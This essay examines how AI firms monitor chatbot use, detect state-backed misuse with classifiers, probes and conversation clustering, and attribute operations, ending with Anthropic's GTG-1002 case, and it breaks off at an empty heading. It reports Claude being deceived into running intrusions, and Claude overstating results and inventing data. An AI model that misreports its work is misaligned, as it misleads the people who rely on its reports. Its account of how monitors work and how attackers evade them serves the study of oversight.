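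Exposure can make an operation seem more effective than it is, however. A user linked to Storm-2035 asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure proved that Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. On a Lawfare podcast that October, Thomas Rid, who had studied leaked documents from Doppelganger, described a "feedback loop" in which belief in a huge threat makes the threat significant. OpenAI took a sensible precaution against this by reporting the operations' low reach, but its figures covered only the operations it had found. Nover reported that Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned against reading too much into the May report for that reason.

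### The first objections

The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to the monitoring. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024), he argued that the companies could have known about the hackers' requests only by spying on chatbot sessions. Readers of his blog replied that email providers similarly scan messages for spam, and that the companies might have spotted the hackers by other means and looked at their chats afterwards. Microsoft's account of the February investigation supports the second point. But the companies still examined the chats, and by October OpenAI's internal investigations were finding networks without an outside lead. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, published on his site, Schneier and a co-author answered that excusing monitoring because everyone expects it shows how far expectations of privacy have shifted.

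A commenter on *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, called it an "interesting coincidence" that the companies had named only countries at odds with the United States.

OpenAI partly answered this in May, when it named STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel, as the operator of Zero Zeno. STOIC had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments, mostly about the war in Gaza, for readers in the United States, Canada and Israel. That month it also began criticising India's ruling party during the country's election, and OpenAI stopped some of that activity within a day. OpenAI was not the only source of evidence, since researchers at the Atlantic Council had exposed part of the operation in March and Meta had also removed accounts tied to STOIC.

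OpenAI named the company behind the campaign, STOIC, but no government. Less than a week later, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million. The story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, cited documents and four Israeli officials. The fake accounts had urged American lawmakers, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military. According to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), the minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the report, and STOIC did not respond to NPR.

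OpenAI may not have known who the client was, since a contractor doesn't need to tell a chatbot who is paying. In October it also disclosed A2Z, which it traced to the United States, and the Rwandan network. After that, the complaint that OpenAI exposed only operations from rival countries was no longer true. It still had some force, though, because the only government bodies OpenAI tied to an operation in the three disclosures were Russian, Iranian or Chinese.

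Another comment on LessWrong raised the risk of false flags, in which one country's hackers imitate another's, and claimed that Microsoft could itself have been all five groups without OpenAI finding out. Nothing supports that suspicion. Other security firms tracked the same five groups under their own names, and Forest Blizzard is APT28, the group whose targets SecureWorks had counted in 2016. The link between those groups and the closed accounts was harder to verify, because neither company published the account details or internet addresses that would have let others test it. OpenAI could compare Microsoft's leads with its own logs, but it depended on Microsoft to know whose infrastructure it was looking at.

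A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* wondered how many of the hackers were "the actual state" and how many only worked near it. OpenAI did not specify this in the announcement and called all five groups "state-affiliated". Microsoft tied Forest Blizzard to a numbered military unit but named no agency for either Chinese group.

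Some critics thought the companies were profiting from a danger they had created. Microsoft's post promoted Copilot for Security, its AI product for defenders. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*, quoted the security veteran Gary McGraw, who asked why Microsoft didn't build more secure models instead of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". This commercial motive is a reason for someone else to check the findings, though it doesn't make them false.

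### Nobody outside to check

The 2024 disclosures did poorly on all three parts of Grant and Keohane's test of accountability: standards, information and sanctions. Microsoft acted on principles it had written itself, and OpenAI enforced its own usage policies. Both companies cited public commitments on AI safety, including, for Microsoft, a White House executive order. But no outside body had set a standard of proof for linking an account to a state.

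The companies also decided what to reveal. Microsoft promised to inform the public "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when warranted". For all three hacking cases in October, OpenAI based its attribution on an assessment from an unnamed "credible source", so readers knew less about where the judgement came from than they had in February. The influence operations were easier to check because their posts were public and OpenAI published some of their web domains, but the prompts and account records stayed private. In June, Goldstein and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta called for more openness in an op-ed, *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024).

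AI companies were also unlikely to face a penalty for a wrong accusation. China's embassy in Washington dismissed the February announcement as "groundless smears", but there was no independent body that the embassy or anyone else could ask to inspect the logs.

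## 2025 to early 2026: how accounts are found and tied to a state

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) placed a meaningful share of such activity in a "gray zone", because translating a text, changing code or building a website can be innocent or abusive depending on who wants it done. A company therefore can't find state-backed users just by looking for forbidden requests. It has to spot accounts that behave oddly, and it needs separate evidence to connect them to a government.

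### Signals, classifiers and probes

Account and network signals, such as the email address behind an account, the place it connects from and the hours when it is active, take the least effort to check, since a company can check most of them without reading anything the user wrote. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Many were active only during narrow periods, and each seemed to be used for a single task, such as converting browser extensions for Apple's App Store or setting up VPNs on Windows servers. This pattern suggests an organised team, but a legitimate software company could look much the same. Companies do not disclose every signal they use, as the hidden markers in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, showed in 2026.

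Classifiers are programs that estimate how likely a request, or the model's reply, is to be harmful. Anthropic built classifiers that monitor both and can block harmful content. It trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with certain dangerous syntheses. Classifiers work best when the harm is visible in the text, so they are far less useful against a translator at a ministry who asks for a polite English email, since that request is harmless in itself.

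Probes read the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that learns, from labelled examples, which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany harmful requests. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum for each token and takes the average:

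score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the lists of numbers for the n tokens, and w is the set of weights the probe has learned. The system converts the score into a value between 0 and 1 and flags the prompt if the value exceeds a chosen threshold. The model produces the internal numbers anyway, so the probe adds only its own small calculation.

Google DeepMind has put probes of this type into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the researchers designed versions that score a text by its most suspicious passage rather than by its average.

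They also combined the two methods. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. When the probe sent about 8 per cent of prompts to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The researchers warned that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

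Hacking requests are hard to filter because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms the most weight when they set their thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced probes that flag potential misuse while Claude is still writing its answer, and it gained the ability to block traffic it considers malicious. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

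A probe's score also doesn't show who the user is. A request to break into a server would get the same score whether it came from a criminal, a student or an intelligence officer.

### Summaries, tips and investigators

Companies can learn more about users by comparing many conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups the summaries by meaning, and a model titles each group so that staff can browse them. In one case, staff found a large group of conversations in which users of many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. After investigating further, Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. A company might find the four accounts in the invented Velmark case the same way, by noticing that they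 all asked for comments about one exiled editor.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected abuse in the months before the 2024 American elections. Many of the groups of conversations it found were benign, such as questions about how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed broke its rules against general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, so a search for foreign interference can turn up mostly local campaigners.

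Summaries can also correct a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic found that its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons had flagged some harmless discussions of the news. A second system reviewed several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to clear them. Anthropic uses similar summaries when Claude operates a computer for a user, and staff review the users the system flags before taking action against them.

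Outside tips provide evidence that chatbot logs don't contain. Anthropic lists "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads, along with its own detection tools, its enforcement team and public information. Published reports can also serve as tips. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that both companies had disrupted the actor behind A2Z. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with a hacking group that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had described publicly.

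Human investigators then decide what the signals mean. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes specialists in enforcement, data science and threat intelligence. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. A small number of designated staff may read flagged conversations in a secure environment before deciding whether to remove an account.

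### Why most alarms are false

An invented example shows why these people are needed. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are linked to states. Its filter catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | State-linked accounts | All other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 |

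The filter raises 100,899 alarms, of which 900 are correct, or about one in 112. Innocent accounts are so numerous that even a filter most people would call very accurate flags a huge number of them by mistake. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about nine innocent accounts in every million.

The same result follows from the odds. Before the filter runs, the odds that any given account is state-linked are 1 to 99,999. The filter is 900 times as likely to flag a state-linked account as an innocent one (90 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 111. Those odds are far too low to justify a ban, let alone a public accusation.

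A good tip makes the same filter's alarms far more reliable. Suppose a security firm sends the company a list of 200 accounts, half of which belong to state operators. The filter would flag 90 of the 100 operators and, on average, 0.1 innocent accounts, so about 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. This may be one reason so many published cases begin with an outside lead or a group that researchers already knew. It also means companies are probably much better at finding familiar operators than new ones.

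Without a tip, someone has to review the 100,899 flagged accounts. At ten minutes per account, that would take about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine people. A large AI company could easily afford this, but its staff would read the private conversations of almost 100,000 innocent people, some of whom will have told the chatbot about their health, marriage or employer.

A second automated stage can reduce that number but cannot replace the reviewers, because the innocent accounts still flagged after several filters are the ones that most resemble guilty accounts. Anthropic found that its classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A reviewer can clear a request about a CV or a game in seconds, but will find it much harder to clear an exile who writes about Chinese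 politics in Chinese through a VPN, or a consultant hired by a bank to attack the bank's own network. These people are likely to get more scrutiny than the average user, and some have good reason to fear it.

The company could protect users' privacy by banning every flagged account without human review, but this would shut out nearly 100,000 innocent users, who would have to appeal to get back in. Human review makes wrongful bans rarer but intrudes on users' privacy, so the company has to choose how much of each harm to accept.

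*Clio* is unusually open about the loss of privacy in safety investigations. When Anthropic uses the system to study how people use Claude, it discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description includes private information. Safety investigations skip both steps because they aim to find particular users, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Strict limits on who may see those results are one of the main remaining protections. Anthropic also exempts some trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, but ordinary subscribers have no such agreement.

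OpenAI counts the networks it has disrupted, but its threat reports omit the number of innocent accounts its staff read while investigating. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge whether the results justify the intrusion.

### The user linked to Chinese law enforcement

Once investigators know that an account is part of an operation, they still have to find out who runs it. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes this work in unusual detail in the case of the user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi.

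In mid-October 2025, the user gave ChatGPT a six-part draft plan to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, blame her for the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over American tariffs, and publish good news about Inner Mongolia, because she had criticised China's human rights record there. To attack her on immigration, the user suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

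Two weeks after the model refused to help, the user returned with a status report that covered the first five topics in the plan but not Inner Mongolia. OpenAI learned more from this clerical work than from the refused request. If it had closed the account in mid-October, it would have had a plan but no sign that anyone had carried it out. Investigators who discover an operation in progress therefore have a reason to keep watching, although waiting lets the operators keep using the tool.

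The rare hashtag named in the status report translates as "right-wing symbiont". From late October on it appeared in small numbers on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, next to cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. A YouTube channel created on 27 October used the hashtag and later switched to a more idiomatic version for the same video. OpenAI took the change as a sign that the operators had updated their own slogan.

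None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't match it word for word with text in its logs, the way it had matched the Rybar tweets. But the timing is strong evidence, because the user described the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts that OpenAI found. Someone who had invented a report after seeing the posts could not have done that.

OpenAI also connected the user to older operations. One prompt mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had tied in May 2024 to Spamouflage, the Chinese propaganda network. This evidence is weaker because anyone could have looked up the site by then.

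An account on X provided another link. In November 2025 it posted five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi. Its only earlier activity was a group of replies in January that insulted the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, both targets of attacks the ChatGPT user had described.

These links make it very likely that the user had inside knowledge of the operation, but they are weaker evidence of who employed the user. For that, OpenAI relied partly on Meta's 2023 attribution of Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and partly on similarities with the American charges against Chinese police officers. It published no account details showing where the user worked. A police officer could have written the reports, but so could a contractor preparing them for the police, and OpenAI's phrase "associated with Chinese law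 enforcement" covers both.

Several of the most serious claims remained unconfirmed. According to the user, operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States, and had sent a social network forged documents from an American county court. The user also claimed that many false complaints had led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, another critic of the Chinese government. OpenAI saw that X had restricted the account and found many impostor accounts under Hui's name, but it could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.

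OpenAI also saw only part of the results. The most popular cartoon it found on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos each had fewer than ten viewers. But the user had reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI may have found only what was left.

### Which evidence would be hard to fake

Some kinds of evidence are much easier to fake than others for someone who wants a company to blame the wrong country. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement, and a determined intelligence service could fake more than an amateur could.

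| Evidence | Example | What a faker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Prompts in Korean or in simplified Chinese characters | Very little |
| Working hours | Activity during business hours in mainland China | Discipline over weeks or months |
| Choice of targets | Phishing aimed at Taiwan's chip industry and critics of the Communist Party | A sustained operation against the same targets |
| Internal documents | Status reports on "cyber special operations" | Many invented documents that agree with one another and with events |
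| Details shared with a known attack | An email address that registered a ChatGPT account and reportedly sent phishing messages | Control of the attackers' mailbox, or a convincing forgery of their address |
| Private text or plans that later turn up in the world | The Rybar tweets; the plan against Takaichi | A part in the operation, or advance knowledge of it |

Evidence near the top of the table is also weak because it fits so many innocent people. Hundreds of millions of people write Chinese and work Chinese office hours, so such a clue raises the odds of guilt only slightly, even when nobody has faked it.

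The evidence at the bottom of the table is strong, but it mostly ties an account to an operation, not an operation to a government. The six matching tweets show that a ChatGPT user supplied text to accounts on X with no declared link to Rybar. OpenAI could not confirm how the text had reached those accounts, and the match does not show who paid for the work. To tie an operation to a state, investigators usually have to use the evidence higher in the table, on language, hours and targets, or rely on what others have already concluded about a known group. Internal documents are the main exception, since they may name the office that commissioned them.

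OpenAI's October 2025 report shows how the company handled this problem in two hacking cases. The Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. The accounts' language, hours and interests were consistent with what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts. That was the right decision on this evidence, because North and South Korea share a language and a time zone.

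OpenAI had more evidence about the accounts that overlapped with the group known to Proofpoint and Volexity: the shared email address, similarities between the users' code and malware that both firms had examined, and targets that fitted China's interests. OpenAI concluded that the users showed "hallmarks consistent with" operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements. It did not name an agency or claim that one had given the orders.

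Even reliable evidence of a user's employer may not show whether the state was responsible for the request. OpenAI also banned accounts that appeared linked to Chinese government entities. Some of the users wanted proposals for large systems to monitor conversations on social media. OpenAI thought these uses were "individual rather than institutional". An official who uses a forbidden chatbot for paperwork may be working for the state without the state having approved the tool, or even the proposal.

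The risk of planted evidence has probably been low so far. A false clue in a private chat works only if the company finds and believes it, and early users had little reason to expect either. That has changed because regular threat reports have shown intelligence services that investigators read these chats and publish what they find.

### Google compares chats with break-ins

Google can sometimes see both the preparation for an attack and the attack itself, because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, the firm that exposed Unit 61398. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into security incidents in 2025. Google's Threat Intelligence Group combines Mandiant's findings with Gemini's records and its own research, and publishes the results in regular AI Threat Tracker reports.

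The benefit is clearest in the case of a group that Google calls UNC6418. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that the group had used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of the same accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A salesperson could have made the same requests to Gemini, but the phishing showed that the group's purpose was malicious. Google still lists UNC6418 as unattributed, however, because it has not established which state, if any, the group worked for.

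Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect information about specific people, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see the group attack those people, but soon afterwards the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan.

Google can also learn an operation's purpose from the code users bring to Gemini. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the Chinese group APT27 used the model to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. One setting sent traffic through three devices in a row, while an ordinary VPN usually uses one. Google concluded that the program was meant for a network that hides where attacks come from.

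Google explains less of its reasoning than OpenAI does when a group already has an established name. The February tracker describes APT42 as "Iranian government-backed" and explains what the group wanted from Gemini, such as a believable persona for approaching a target whose biography the group had supplied. It does not explain how Google knew that the Gemini accounts belonged to APT42. The state link comes from years of earlier research on the group, so the claim about Gemini depends on Google having matched the accounts to APT42 correctly, and outsiders cannot see how it did so. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote ten pages about the user who targeted Takaichi and printed screenshots of many of the posts it had found, which readers could look up.

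Mandiant's work also lets Google study attacks in which the hackers used another company's model, though Google can't see the prompts in those cases. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. It had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe that the model was Gemini. Its evidence was the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting a model, but much weaker evidence than a log of the model writing the code.

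Google's advantage is largely confined to hacking, because Mandiant investigates break-ins and influence operations often don't involve one. In both February and May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists had used Gemini to help write articles and create other material, but that it had not found the results in circulation. By then, OpenAI had matched its models' output to posts on X and Telegram.

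The trackers also show a change in how attackers use AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy new kinds of malware that call on AI models while running. Three months later, Google still saw no breakthrough by state-backed groups. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Google had found what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without human involvement. Data on a server used in the attack suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

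Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code and did not name a group or a state. Otto's account of the attack suggests that attackers' working hours may stop being a useful clue, because software that works without supervision can run at any time. Investigators have used that clue since Mandiant watched Unit 61398 log in from Shanghai.

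## November 2025: the Claude espionage case and the dispute over proof

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) named the group GTG-1002. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. GTG-1002 had Claude carry out much of the intrusion, whereas the state hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in 2024 had mostly used chatbots for routine help.

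Commentators often combined three claims that rest on different evidence: that the campaign took place, that Claude worked largely on its own, and that China was responsible. The introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* stated all three as fact in a single sentence. Details also changed in the retelling. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying Anthropic had claimed that the group breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

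### Anthropic's account

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models can do, explained the detection to Congress that December. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic runs classifiers for hacking requests and rules that search for known patterns. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

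The hackers had built a program that gave Claude one task after another, connected it to common security tools and carried results from one task to the next. They deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. A human operator chose each target, and Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. After the operator approved an attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems. At one technology company, it searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. The operators made the final decision about what to take, and Anthropic saw signs that they also passed their access on to other teams.

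Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

The false results also complicate the evidence, because a log of Claude reporting a successful break-in does not show that the break-in happened. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not explain how. Confirmation from the victims would be the most convincing method, and Anthropic had contacted at least some of them. Its investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, so they, like the hackers, had to check the model's work.

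### The missing indicators

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, so readers could not search their own networks for signs of the group. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report gave readers nothing to act on and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted him as suspecting that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being "called out" over this. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

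The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security specialist known as djnn as saying that such a report normally contains indicators, the hackers' tools and advice for defenders. Anthropic had not even named the open-source tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators with its own report on a group it believed was using language models.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said it had not wanted to share them with the public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

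This reply answers part of the criticism. Organisations that received the indicators could look for the group, and if Anthropic had invented the campaign, some of them would probably have noticed that the indicators matched nothing. But a company without an agreement could not check whether it had been a target, and independent researchers could not compare the hackers' servers with those of known Chinese groups. Secrecy can be justified because publication tells hackers which servers to abandon, as Mandiant's 2013 report on Unit 61398 did. Klein did not give CyberScoop that reason, and Anthropic published indicators with its September 2026 report.

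One of Beaumont's two complaints also weakens the other. If existing security software already catches the tools, most defenders lost little when Anthropic withheld the indicators. People who wanted to test the accusation against China lost more, because indicators such as server addresses can connect a new operation to an old one.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. When the American senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun replied that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour their own firms, were manipulating Murphy. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published such models, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic did not ask for restrictions on open models in the November report, and neither did Graham in his testimony, though he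 did ask for government testing of models and controls on chip exports. Even if LeCun was right about the motive, the campaign could still have been real.

The existence of the campaign is the best supported of the three claims. Anthropic was describing the use of its own product, which it could observe directly, and a senior employee repeated the account under oath. If the company had invented the campaign, it would have had to rely on every organisation and authority it said it had told to stay silent. Still, everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. No victim appears to have come forward, so outsiders cannot establish how much the hackers stole or how serious the intrusions were.

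### How much Claude did alone

Anthropic was inconsistent about what the 80 to 90 per cent measured. The full report applied the figure to tactical work, while the shorter accompanying announcement applied it to the whole campaign. Graham described it to Congress as a share of the work that had previously required humans. The full report also gives typical times for two parts of an attack, from which one can calculate the operator's share. The last column below pairs the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.

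| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

These shares are much lower than the 10 to 20 per cent of total effort that Anthropic attributed to humans. Either Anthropic measured something other than time, or it included human work that the two examples leave out. Graham also gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would be ten-elevenths of the labour, or about 91 per cent.

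None of these figures seems to include the work of building the framework. Klein called this the hardest part of the entire system and said that people had done it. The group could use the framework again, so leaving it out makes sense when estimating how easily the group could attack its next target, but it is misleading when judging whether an amateur could have run the campaign.

Anthropic treated the speed of the operation as proof of autonomy. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The speed does show automation, since no person could work that fast by hand, but a simple script can send rapid requests without making any decisions. Claude's choices are better evidence of autonomy. According to the report, it wrote attack code for a weakness it had found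 and worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems. Anthropic described these actions but published no prompts or code that would let outsiders judge them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more detail. She wrote that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable the results were. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) reported that many people in the security industry found the AI's role unclear.

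The human operators made the most important decisions themselves. Anthropic estimated that they intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack, for example to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the removal of data. A mistake at any of these points could expose the whole operation, so these brief human decisions may have mattered more than hours of scanning. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that "human orchestration still anchors key elements", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times.

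Some critics doubted that a model could do so much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. His objection looks much weaker now, because by November 2026 Google had found an apparently fully automated attack. That finding doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage, but it makes the general story much easier to believe.

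Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if most of the attacks failed, and whether hackers using their usual methods would have done better. Nobody can tell from the published evidence, because Anthropic had no comparable campaign without AI against the same targets. A low success rate may still have suited the group if AI let one operator get into a few valuable networks out of 30 and the alternative was to employ ten people.

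Claude probably did much of the hands-on work. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company never clearly defined what it measured. The announcement's phrase "without substantial human intervention" is too strong, because people built the framework, chose the targets and approved each major step.

### The evidence against China

The November report said the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but gave no grounds for the attribution. The announcement added that Anthropic held this view "with high confidence". One critic asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence for the attribution, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* printed its answer that there was none. A chatbot's answer alone is not proof, but readers of the 13-page report will find no such evidence either.

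Klein told CyberScoop that the attribution was based partly on overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The group's targets also matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. He also said there was other evidence he could not disclose. In December, Graham told Congress that the group had hidden behind a private network that it controlled, and that its members took lunch breaks on Chinese time.

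Three rival explanations are worth testing: a contractor ran the operation, an imitator ran it to get China blamed, or it was a Chinese operation that was meant to be seen.

| Evidence | Contractor | Imitator | Chinese operation meant to be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with earlier Chinese groups | Fits, if the firm had worked with or for them | Hard to fake without access to their network | Fits; familiar traces would help |
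| Targets that suit the ministry | Fits | Easy to choose, costly to attack | Fits |
| Office hours, lunch breaks and weekends | Fits | Needs only discipline | Fits |
| Pause on a holiday | Fits | Easy to fake | Fits |
| Undisclosed evidence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The working hours, lunch breaks and days off should count as one piece of evidence, because anyone who works in a Chinese office, or pretends to, will show all of them. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia also share Beijing's time zone. A holiday could help to tell these places apart, but neither Klein nor Graham said which one they meant. China had no public holiday between early June and the end of September 2025, and Anthropic dates the first confirmed attack to around the start of September. The group may have paused earlier, while it was still preparing, or on an occasion that was not an official day off. Anthropic could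 clear this up by giving the date.

The choice of targets is difficult to assess because Anthropic did not name them. The categories alone show very little, since technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies would interest most large intelligence services, and criminals would want to break into some of them too. A list of names might show a pattern that only China's interests explain, and Anthropic presumably had such a list in mind.

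The strongest disclosed clue is that the attackers used a private network linked to earlier espionage. Hiding their location means little by itself, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and even innocent users there have to disguise where they are. How much the network link proves depends on whether other researchers correctly attributed the earlier operations and whether only state hackers could use the network. Outsiders cannot check either point because Anthropic did not name the network or the earlier groups.

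A contractor is the hardest alternative to exclude, because a Chinese hacking firm would leave every trace that Klein described. There is evidence that the operators handed access to other teams, but a firm might do that for a client, one government unit might do it for another, and criminals sell access too. "State-sponsored" would still be accurate if the ministry had ordered the work, but not if a firm had broken in on its own initiative and hoped to find a buyer later. Anthropic has disclosed no order, payment or client that would distinguish the two cases.

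An imitator is the least likely of the three. It would have had to attack about 30 real organisations, work Chinese hours for weeks and gain access to a network tied to Chinese hackers. The deception would have worked only if Anthropic had noticed the operation and drawn the intended conclusion.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, argued that the hackers "did want to be seen". She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model and would have known that a large American company was likely to catch it. She suggested that Beijing wanted to show Washington what its hackers could do. The security researcher known as The Grugq similarly asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

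The simplest explanation is that the hackers used Claude because it was better at the job. Graham told Congress that they chose an American model because American models were the most advanced, and he credited restrictions on chip exports to China for that lead. This explanation suited Anthropic, which wanted to keep the restrictions, but it is still plausible. People linked to the Chinese state had already used ChatGPT and Gemini, and in August 2025 Anthropic had reported that Chinese hackers used Claude against targets in Vietnam. GTG-1002 also put a lot of effort into hiding, which would be odd for a group that wanted publicity. If Saade is right, China was still responsible but had a different motive.

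The operators probably worked in China or for Chinese clients, judging by the disclosed evidence. State sponsorship is plausible, and Anthropic may well have the evidence to justify its high confidence, but it withheld the details that would distinguish a ministry's operation from a private firm's.

### Repetition without confirmation

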